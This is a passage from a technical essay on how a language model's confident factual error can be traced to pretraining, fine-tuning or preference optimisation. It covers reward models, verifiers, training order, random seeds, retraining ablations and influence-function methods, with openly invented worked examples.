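A removal effect requires rerunning the later stages, so it is a total effect, but we still need to state what the rerun includes. The rebuilt reward model above used the old comparisons, whose answers came from the old SFT checkpoint. A full rerun would sample new answers and have labellers compare them, which could change the reward again.

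The saved checkpoints don't show whether the reward would have changed. The next table compares a case where the rebuilt reward model still adds 3 with the case where it adds −1.

| | Rebuilt reward model adds 3 | Rebuilt reward model adds −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SFT checkpoint | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Final model | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Final model after alternative pretraining | 0.731 | 0.047 |
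| **Total effect of pretraining** | 0.251 | 0.935 |

Examining the saved reward model wouldn't resolve this either, because it adds 3 in both columns. Someone who knew the direct effect exactly still wouldn't know whether the total effect was the same size or almost four times as large.

### Would an independent reward break the link?

Developers could build the reward model from an unrelated language model, or replace it with a verifier, a program that checks each answer against a known solution and returns 1 or 0. Each option removes some of the ways the pretrained model shapes the reward.

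| | Starting weights | Compared answers | Unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from an unrelated language model | Closed | Open, unless the answers also come from elsewhere | Open |
| Rule-based verifier | Closed | Closed | No extrapolation, but the policy still determines which answers get a score |

With an unrelated reward model and a fixed set of comparisons from elsewhere, removing the misleading text from the Lyon model's corpus would leave the reward at 3. The total effect of pretraining would then equal the direct effect, 0.251.

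However, an unrelated reward model may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of a different kind of automated judge.

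Two models can share an error without the pretraining data of one affecting the other. If two companies' corpora both contain a page that confuses the person from Nantes with a namesake from Lyon, deleting it from one corpus has no effect on a reward model built from the other, but that reward model may still score "Lyon" highly. Building the reward model from a separate corpus would therefore make the effect of pretraining easier to measure, but might not prevent the error.

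It may also make the reward model less useful for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3, an open model. Reward models from the Tulu 3 line mostly gave good results, but several top-scoring ones from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the checkpoint. Both lines start from the same pretrained Llama model, so the experiment tested a mismatch in later training and doesn't show what unrelated pretraining would do.

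A verifier avoids extrapolation, because it applies the same check to familiar and unfamiliar answers. But it can reward "Nantes" only if the policy samples it, and eight samples from the SFT checkpoint would probably all be wrong or "I don't know" and score 0. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the other rewards in its group, so a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal.

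In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, then tested them on facts that were not in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. When a model had initially got a test question wrong, its chance of getting it right after training depended on how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples taken before training.

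| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of errors that training corrected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

So which errors this reward could fix still depended largely on which answers the earlier stages had made likely. But training also corrected the model on some questions whose right answer had never appeared in the samples. Questions of this kind made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. Over many rounds of sampling, the right answer to some of them appeared, and the reward then made it more likely.

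*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Such a reward gives credit for partial progress, which is hard to imagine when the answer is a one-word birthplace.

A reward based on checking facts may also depend on a pretrained model. Yang and colleagues found that exact text matching rejected correct answers with different wording and produced only marginal gains, so they used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the checker. It agreed with human judgements on 92% of 200 answers and accepted none that people had rejected. One of the three models they trained was a smaller Qwen model from the same generation, so for that model the reward was not fully independent of the policy's family.

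Even a reward that contains no information can have different effects on models with different pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast and attributed it to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data, though other researchers offer different explanations.

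A verifier doesn't prevent confident errors either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even when its answers were wrong. Like most benchmarks, such a reward gives the wrong answer "Lyon" the same score as "I don't know". If those were the only two answers and β were 0.1, scoring wrong answers 0.3 below "I don't know" would lower the probability of "Lyon" from 0.731 to 0.119. To apply that penalty, the developers would need to know the correct birthplace, and for obscure people they often won't.

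## The order of training and chance change the result

The eight models in the invented table all went through the stages in the usual order, and each gave "Lyon" a single probability. Real training is path-dependent, so the final model depends on the order of training and on chance as well as on the data. Two teams could use the same corpus, SFT examples and preferences, and only one team's model might make the Lyon error.

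### Why updates do not commute

Two operations commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but adding 3 and doubling don't, because doubling has a larger effect on a larger number. Training updates generally don't commute either. Each update uses a gradient to determine which way to move the weights to reduce the loss, and that gradient depends on where the previous update left the weights.

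Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of "Lyon" against "I don't know". It starts at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. There are two training examples, one with the answer "I don't know" and one with the answer "Lyon". With the usual loss and a step size of 2, an update on "I don't know" lowers the log-odds by twice the probability of "Lyon", and an update on "Lyon" raises the log-odds by twice the probability of "I don't know".

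| Order of the two examples | "Lyon" at the start | After one update | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", then "Lyon" | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.613 |
| "Lyon", then "I don't know" | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.387 |

Whichever update comes first moves the log-odds by 1. In the top row, this gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.731, so the update on "Lyon" moves the log-odds back by 1.46 and more than cancels the first. If both updates had used the gradient at the starting point, they would have cancelled exactly.

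The order of two single updates hardly matters when the steps are small. With steps a tenth of the size, the final probability is 0.501 or 0.499. But ten such steps on one example followed by ten on the other give 0.58 or 0.42, depending on which example came first. Alternating between the examples would keep the probability close to 0.5. Order matters here because the training comes in blocks, as it does when developers train in stages.

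In on-policy training, an early update also changes the data that later updates train on. If "Nantes" had a probability of 0.001, as before, eight samples would almost certainly miss it. If an earlier update had raised that probability to 0.1, there would be a 57% chance of sampling it at least once, and the reward could then reinforce the right answer.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two ways of measuring the effect of such an early update. Both rerun training without the update, but one reuses the recorded later data (replay), while the other lets the changed model collect new data. In a simple example where a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, the two measurements have opposite signs. So an update that seems helpful in a replay may be harmful when the model collects its own data. Rege also proves that replays cannot in general reveal the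 effect measured with newly collected data, even if someone replays every possible continuation, because they show how the model would respond to given data but not how removing the update would have altered the chance of getting those data.

### Experiments with the order of stages

In the most direct comparison, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SRFT*) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with SFT alone, with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and with both in each order, then averaged its accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

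| Training after the base model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
| RL only | 49.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5% |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4% |

SFT raised accuracy by 13.3 points when it came first and lowered it by 12.0 points when it came after RL. RL followed by SFT scored 10 points lower than SFT alone, which suggests that the last stage does not simply overwrite the one before. Penalising drift from the RL checkpoint raised the RL-then-SFT score only to 38.3%. Fu and colleagues suggest that RL leaves the model's probability so concentrated that the model has trouble learning from later examples.

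The Shapley value averages over different routes through a table that all end at the same model. In these results, the two training orders end at different models, one 18.5 points better than the base model and the other 3.4 points better, so there is no common total to divide.

A more recent paper, *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared SFT with two methods that train a model on its own answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers a verifier marks as correct. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a larger teacher model scores every token of the smaller student model's answers. The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, with six mathematics tests and one science test.

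Some students first trained with SFT on the teacher's solutions and others with OPD, using almost the same questions in the same order. The two groups had similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of the same RLVR training, the OPD group scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT group scored between 33.4% and 36.8%. So two checkpoints with similar accuracy can respond very differently to the same later training. Differences in entropy did not explain the gap, because the two groups overlapped on that measure too.

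The effect of OPD itself depended on what came before it.

| Student before OPD | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.9% | 29.2% | +10.3 |
| After 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.3% | +1.9 |
| After RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% | −10.1 |

The student that started with the highest accuracy finished with the lowest. Distillation kept moving the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, as intended, while the student's accuracy fell.

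RLVR followed by OPD gave 28.4%, against at least 38.5% for OPD followed by RLVR. The reversal is not perfectly clean, because each stage had a fixed mathematics dataset, so swapping the methods also swapped the data each was trained on. Acikgoz and colleagues also point out that their ranges cover different stopping points for the first stage, not repeated runs with new random seeds. With two smaller students, OPD before RLVR again led to better final accuracy than SFT before RLVR, but the OPD-trained students were already ahead when RLVR began.

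Developers who work on one stage at a time can miss such effects. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with RLVR. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RLVR. Repeating the SFT data more times raised a Qwen model's score after SFT but lowered its final score. A Mistral model's accuracy improved faster during SFT when it trained on the shortest examples rather than random ones, but the final model was worse.

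Kang and colleagues observe that when the final model performs worse than expected, it is hard to tell whether RL or the SFT checkpoint caused the problem, which causes friction when separate teams own the two stages. They could predict the final result better from how often the SFT checkpoint produced at least one correct answer in many attempts, which fits Yang and colleagues' results on factual questions. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar dependence in small synthetic tasks. Models that had mastered every step of a task could still fail to improve under RL if they never sampled a complete solution, but a little supervised training on complete solutions made large gains possible.

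All of these studies measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics, so they bear only indirectly on confident factual errors. A model can often work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to remember a birthplace, and an accuracy score doesn't measure how much probability a wrong answer received. Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT makes later squeezing worse is closer to the Lyon case, because squeezing changes the probabilities directly. Qu also cites work in which SFT followed by RL tended to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint could also increase the number of problems the model solved when given many attempts. Neither result shows that a different order would have prevented the Lyon error.

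### The same example can help early and harm later

Order matters within a stage as well. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of living things such as dogs, sparrows and pines. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later one mammal from another. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" during the first phase, because both are animals, but made the network worse at "sparrow" once it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

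To check this, they retrained the network without "dog", and its error on the other items showed the same reversal. They also removed examples for short periods only. Removing an example did the most damage when its estimated influence was at its peak.

Influence functions, a standard tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, do not account for the order of training. They estimate what would change if one example counted slightly less in training, using the slope and curvature of the loss at the final weights. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Under these assumptions, every order would lead to the same weights. But the loss of a neural network has many low points, and the order of the data can affect which one training reaches.

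The effect of removing a page about a painter born in Lyon might similarly depend on where the page appears in the pretraining corpus. Early in pretraining, the page could teach the model that French people tend to be born in French cities, which raises the probability of both "Lyon" and "Nantes" for the person in the example. Later, when the model is learning which person goes with which city, the same page could raise the probability of "Lyon" and lower that of "Nantes".

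*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such shifts in real pretraining. It studied 18 training runs from Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, and its offshoot PolyPythias, and estimated whether each sampled piece of text moved the weights towards or away from their final values. Literature tended to have more of this influence early in training, and scientific and technical text had more later. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the share of text that moved the weights away from their final values rose from at most about 1% in the first half of training to 8–10% near the end. The measure covers the weights as a whole, so it can't show whether any particular text made an answer more or less likely.

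### A stable average can hide changing errors

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size used the same data and settings but different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

Overall accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but the runs often disagreed on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If two models each chose the four options equally often on a multiple-choice test, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they gave different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

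*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that these models gave to the next token. Models with different seeds mostly agreed on common words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. The name of a city in a sentence about an obscure person is more like the words they agreed on less. However, the larger models became more alike again late in training while the smallest did not, so today's much larger models may vary less than these.

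Fine-tuning also adds variation. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% and hardly changed from seed to seed. On average, any two runs gave the same answer to 94.78% of the questions, and both were right on 82.44%.

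For 1,000 questions, that means each run makes about 150 errors. With another seed, about 26 of them disappear and about 26 new ones appear. The average doesn't change because the gains and losses cancel out, but roughly one error in six depends on the seed. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the same calculation gives about 60%. Accuracy on COPA was also much less stable.

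Most of the BoolQ errors did recur, which suggests that they came from something the runs shared, such as the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data. Average accuracies alone don't show whether errors recur. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, for example, three fine-tuning runs scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% on factual questions from TriviaQA, but they could have made the same errors or quite different ones.

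### One retrained run is one draw

Because single answers vary like this, retraining the Lyon model once gives only one draw from a distribution of possible models. Suppose that across many runs with the actual data but different seeds, the log-odds of "Lyon" are normally distributed with a mean of 4. With the alternative SFT dataset, the mean is 2, as in the eight-version example. A confident error requires log-odds of at least 2.94. The table shows how often such an error would occur for three invented values of the standard deviation between runs.

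| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Confident error with actual SFT | Confident error with alternative SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 85% | 17% |
| 2 | 70% | 32% |

If the standard deviation is 0.25, one retrained model would be almost enough to show what SFT did. If it is 1, the retrained model still has a 17% chance of making the confident error, and the developer might wrongly conclude that SFT made no difference. The developer could also credit a change with removing the error when it had no effect, because a new run with the original SFT data would avoid the error 15% of the time.

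SFT therefore affects this error by changing a distribution. In the middle row, it lowers the chance of a confident error from 85% to 17%. A developer with one trained model doesn't know which row applies.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the right way to think about the influence of training data in general, and show that the mean can be misleading. In a small artificial task, removing one example shifted the model's average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Likewise, in the last column of the table, the mean is 2 in every row, but the chance of a confident error rises from almost nothing to 32% as the spread grows.

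Chance also affects methods that estimate influence without retraining. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common ones gave the same example very different scores when only the shuffling of the data changed.

### The actual model had one order and one seed

Someone investigating the Lyon error could reply that the deployed model has one fixed training history, with one data order and one seed, rather than a distribution of possible histories. On this view, the question is what caused the error in that history.

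Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show that this question can have a precise answer. Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different. Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the initial weights and data order fixed, and predict how this particular model would have turned out. They tested their method by removing random 1% subsets of the instruction data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the losses measured after retraining.

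The model's actual training gives only one of the eight versions in the table, so anyone dividing the error among the stages must choose a training order and a seed for each of the other seven. Keeping the original order and seed is natural when the change is small. Ilyas and Engstrom remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves every other example in its place.

When a whole stage is replaced, it may be unclear what keeping the original order means. If the alternative SFT dataset contains different examples, they cannot be put in the original order. Even deleting one document can disturb the rest of a corpus. The Pythia training code, for example, shuffles documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so removing one and repacking would shift the text after it into different sequences. In on-policy training, a model with different probabilities will sample different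 answers even from the same seed.

Training twice with the same seed can produce different models even when nothing else changes. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes two RL runs with the same training data and seed that ended with average scores of 0.5343 and 0.5333. The differences came from the order in which the hardware added numbers, the sampling of answers and how the scoring work was spread across devices.

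A result from one fixed training history may not hold for another. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many ordinary training setups are not smooth, meaning that a tiny change in an example's weight can change the result erratically. In such a setup, removing the misleading text might prevent the Lyon error with the original seed but not with another. The result for the original seed would still be true of the deployed model, and it may be what an investigator wants. But a team deciding whether to change the data for its next model needs the distribution of results across seeds, because that model will have a new seed.

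## Retraining without one stage

The most direct way to find out what a stage did is to retrain the model without it. To measure the removal effect of SFT on the Lyon error, the developers would start from the saved base model, skip SFT or run it on other data, run preference optimisation again, and give the new model the original prompt. This procedure leaves several choices open, so two careful teams could report different numbers for the same stage.

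### Skipping a stage or replacing it

Developers can't usefully skip pretraining, because without it the model would hardly produce sentences. They can only edit the corpus or replace it. Switching to another company's base model is cheaper than pretraining again, but it also changes the architecture, the size and the rest of the corpus.

A model can be trained without SFT, but its answers may not be in a comparable form. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to opinion surveys, using five different sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. All five start with SFT because it teaches the model to put an option number where the answer belongs, which both the later stages and the scoring rely on. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) shows the kind of distortion that can arise without SFT. Its 350-million-parameter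 base model produced some empty or irrelevant replies, which sometimes gave it a lower harmfulness score than the model trained with DPO.

The same problem could arise in the Lyon case. Suppose a model that went straight from pretraining to preference optimisation gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.06 and the other three answers 0.02 between them. The remaining 0.92 goes to line breaks and the opening words of further questions. Removing SFT has lowered the probability of "Lyon" by 0.92, but most of that drop reflects a change of format, since "Lyon" still has three quarters of the probability given to the four answers.

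Classification avoids this problem because the model can only choose among fixed labels. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small, older model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 90.05% after SFT and DPO, 89.87% after SFT alone and 89.46% after DPO alone. Removing SFT lowered accuracy by 0.59 points and removing DPO lowered it by 0.18, even though a model with neither would have had no trained classifier. The DPO pairs set the correct label against the wrong one, so both stages trained the model to do nearly the same thing and either could replace the other. Feng and Yang ran each version once, so the small differences may be noise.

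### What to rerun, and from what state

After replacing SFT, the developers can measure its direct effect by keeping the old preference pairs and reward model, or its total effect by regenerating both from the new SFT checkpoint.

In the eight-version example, SFT on a dataset that includes examples of declining leaves the checkpoint at log-odds of −1 for "Lyon". The old preferences add 3, which gives 2. If the new checkpoint writes clearer, more helpful refusals that labellers like better, the rebuilt reward model might add only 1, which gives 0. The table compares these two results with the model that skipped SFT.

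| What takes the place of the actual SFT | Preference pairs and reward model | Probability of "Lyon" | Removal effect of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset with examples of declining | Kept | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Dataset with examples of declining | Regenerated | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| Nothing | Kept | 0.060 | 0.922 |

All three figures measure how removing the same stage affects the same error, so a figure such as 0.101 means little unless the reader knows which row it comes from.

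The state of the optimiser is a smaller choice. Many optimisers use momentum, so each update also depends on a fading sum of earlier gradients. With the common setting of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still contributes 35% as much as it did at first. Most optimisers also change the learning rate on a schedule. Suppose the rate falls steadily to zero over 10,000 steps and the developers cut out steps 1,000 to 6,000. If the remaining steps keep their original rates, they start at 40% of the peak. If they instead use the rates scheduled from step 1,000 onwards, they start at 90% and change the weights much more.

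In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) skipped a whole stage by resuming from the last checkpoint before it and running the next stage on its original data, with the momentum and schedule reset. This matches how developers usually run stages, as separate jobs. When skipping a few bad batches within one run, the team instead let the schedule advance as if the batches had been there.

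### The cost of every combination

Two versions of each of three stages give eight combinations, and five seeds for each make 40 pipelines. Suppose one pretraining run takes 100 units of compute, an SFT run 1 and a preference optimisation run 3. Running all 40 pipelines separately would take 4,160 units. If pipelines share their early stages, ten pretraining runs, 20 SFT runs and 40 preference runs are enough, and the total falls to 1,140. But models that share a pretraining run also share its chance effects, so there are only five independent pretraining runs for each corpus.

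Finding only the removal effect of SFT for the existing base model takes ten runs of SFT and preference optimisation, five with the actual SFT data and five with the alternative. These runs use 40 units of compute, about 1% of what 40 separate pipelines would use.

Five seeds per combination may be enough to detect the effect of removing a stage but too few to detect an interaction between stages. If the log-odds of "Lyon" vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two combinations has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63, so an SFT effect of 2 is unlikely to be chance. To see whether SFT has a different effect with another corpus, the developers must subtract one difference from another, which raises the standard error to 0.89. An interaction of 1 could easily be chance. Halving the standard error takes 20 seeds per combination, or 160 pipelines. The number of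 pipelines also doubles with every stage added. A recipe with eight steps, like Amazon's, has 256 combinations and would need 1,280 pipelines at five seeds each.

Developers could avoid most of these runs if the parts did not interact, since they could train on each part alone and predict the results of combining them. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this within preference optimisation, using groups of three, six and nine data sources and four base models. The predicted and actual results for a group differed by no more than twice the variation that retraining alone produced, and changing the order of the sources made no more difference than that. With nine sources, this method could replace up to 511 runs with nine. But all the sources were used at the same stage and with the same training method, so the result gives little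 reason to expect that developers could predict the combined effects of pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation in this way.

### Estimating the effect from a record of training

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid retraining altogether. They define the effect of a stage as a difference between potential outcomes, a statistical term for what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it:

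τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Y(1) is the performance of the actual final model on some example. Y(0) is the performance of a model that skipped the stage's updates but went through all the others. In their experiments, performance is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a label. If the model without the stage gave "Lyon" 0.881, τ would be log 0.982 − log 0.881, or 0.109.

Developers can observe Y(1) but have to estimate Y(0). The estimator, which Zhang and colleagues call the AA-Score (for accountability attribution), tracks the effect of each update through the rest of training. If one SFT step moves the weight of a single-weight model by 0.5, the gap between the weight with and without that move changes at every later step by a factor of about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. When η is 0.1, ten later steps shrink the gap to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17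 if h is 1, or widen it to 0.5 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.30 if h is −1. Multiplying the final gap by the slope of performance with respect to the weight gives the effect of that step, and the score for a stage is the sum of these effects over its steps. A real network has millions of weights or more, so the curvature becomes a matrix, and the full calculation also includes momentum and weight decay.

The calculation treats the curvature along the actual training run as if it also applied to the run without the stage. This becomes less accurate as the two runs move apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that

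|τ − estimate| ≤ ½ L D² exp(2ηΛT).

D is the total size of the changes that the stage's steps made at the time, η is now the largest learning rate, and Λ describes how quickly nearby training runs can diverge. T is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. L depends mainly on how smooth the loss and the performance measure are, but it also grows with T.

If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is 7.4 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before. This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller. But the guarantee is weakest for pretraining, which makes the largest changes and has all the other training after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects of early stages are fundamentally hard to attribute when training is unstable.

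The first test of the method used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its training data contained only one 4, at step 30, and the estimator correctly gave that step the largest effect on recognising 4s. Three larger tests then compared the estimates with real retraining, each using three stages of training on different data. A ResNet image network learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. A Gemma 3 language model learned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, with stages on comments about religion, race and gender. Another image network learned to spot enlarged hearts in X-rays from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. The table gives the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated effect of each stage and the effect measured by retraining without it.

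| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In eight of the nine cells, the estimator did better than an earlier method designed for single training examples. The CelebA results improve towards the end of training, as the bound would suggest, but the X-ray results are worst for the last stage. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, so halving every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged.

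Developers can still use the scores to decide which stages to examine. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, so a model can learn to rely on gender. Zhang and colleagues divided a training run into ten stages and retrained the model without the two that seemed to contribute most to its learning about gender. The log-probability of the gender label fell by 0.113. Leaving out the stage with the most negative score raised it by 0.086.

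The method has larger gaps when applied to the Lyon error. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* opens with a diagram of a model that answers "Paris" after pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment, but none of its experiments uses such a pipeline. The three larger tasks start from pretrained networks, and every stage is a short supervised run on at most a few thousand examples. No experiment includes a reward model. The calculation also keeps all later training data fixed, so in a full pipeline it could estimate only the direct effect.

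Because the estimator adds up the effects of single steps, it leaves out interactions between them. Suppose an SFT dataset contains two groups of examples, either of which is enough to teach the model to guess. Removing just one group changes little, so each gets a small score and the sum is small too, even though removing both might prevent the error.

Confident errors raise a further difficulty because the slope of the log-probability, 1 − p, is close to zero when p is close to 1. The table shows a first-order estimate for the eight-version example, where the stages add 3, 2 and 3 to the log-odds.

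| Stage | First-order estimate of the effect on log-probability | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.054 | 0.295 |
| SFT | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.054 | 0.295 |

The estimates are between a fifth and a third of the true values. If performance were measured in log-odds instead, they would be exactly right here, because each stage adds a fixed amount on that scale. The method works with any smooth measure, so log-odds would be the better choice for an answer with a probability of 0.98.

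The calculation also needs the gradients and optimiser states from every step. Saving these made training take three to four times as long for a small image network, but only 10–20% longer when most of a language model's weights were frozen. The largest language model in these timing tests had 410 million parameters. Developers who kept only one checkpoint per stage would have to approximate the missing values.

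### Tracing influence to documents and between examples

The AA-Score treats a stage as a whole, but an investigator may want to find the particular pages behind "Lyon". *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends influence functions to trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to pretraining documents.

The calculation has two steps. The first uses the curvature of the pretraining loss to work out how the base model's weights would move if one document counted slightly more. The second uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss to work out how much of that movement reaches the tuned model. For the second step, Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning reached a good solution near the base model's weights, as if the loss had included a penalty for moving away from them. In the two pairs of models they checked, the distance between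 base and tuned weights was at most 8% of the size of the base weights.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the method could find the sentences that state the answers to simple factual questions, such as "Where was X born?" With suitable settings, it did better than both ordinary influence functions and searching for matching words, but they describe even the best results as far from perfect retrieval.

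In one of their examples, the instruction-tuned model dolly-v2-3b wrongly claimed that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score is relevant but contradicts the claim. It explains that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. For "Lyon", the top result could likewise be an accurate biography of the person from Nantes. To save time, the method scores only documents whose meaning is close to the question, so it could also miss pages that made the model more likely to guess French cities in general. The method can identify pages to try removing, but showing that a page caused the error still requires retraining.

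Influence functions usually score a group of examples by adding up their individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. The term is positive when the two examples change the model in similar ways and negative when they work against each other.

Suppose two nearly identical pages confuse the person from Nantes with a namesake. Removing either page alone would move a weight by 0.1, and the loss on the correct answer has a slope of −1 and a curvature of 4 with respect to that weight. Removing one page therefore changes the loss by −0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1² = −0.08. Removing both moves the weight by 0.2 and changes the loss by −0.2 + ½ × 4 × 0.2² = −0.12, whereas adding the two separate effects gives −0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the pair term, 4 × 0.1 × 0.1.

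Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets, using groups of similar examples. The pair term raised the rank correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. They also used the pair term to choose 5% of a pool of instruction data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting models averaged 66.9 over seven tests, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by adding up individual influences, which ignores interactions.

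This method recovers interactions between examples in a single training run, but not between stages, because it still adds up the changes that examples make to the weights. The pair term only corrects for how those changes combine in the final loss. When pretraining changes what an SFT example teaches, the example changes the weights differently. An earlier method tried to model how examples alter one another's effect on the weights, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable.

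### Experiments that vary more than one stage

Crossed experiments can detect interactions between stages directly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which made 12 models. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better when described as having "90% survival" than "10% mortality".

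Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base model and then by instruction dataset to see which resembled one another. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer models are to their own group than to the other. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Grouping by base model also worked better for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. They conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

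That conclusion is tentative because even 0.104 is a weak separation. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so switching between them changes much more than the corpus. With more similar base models or less similar datasets, the comparison might give the opposite result.

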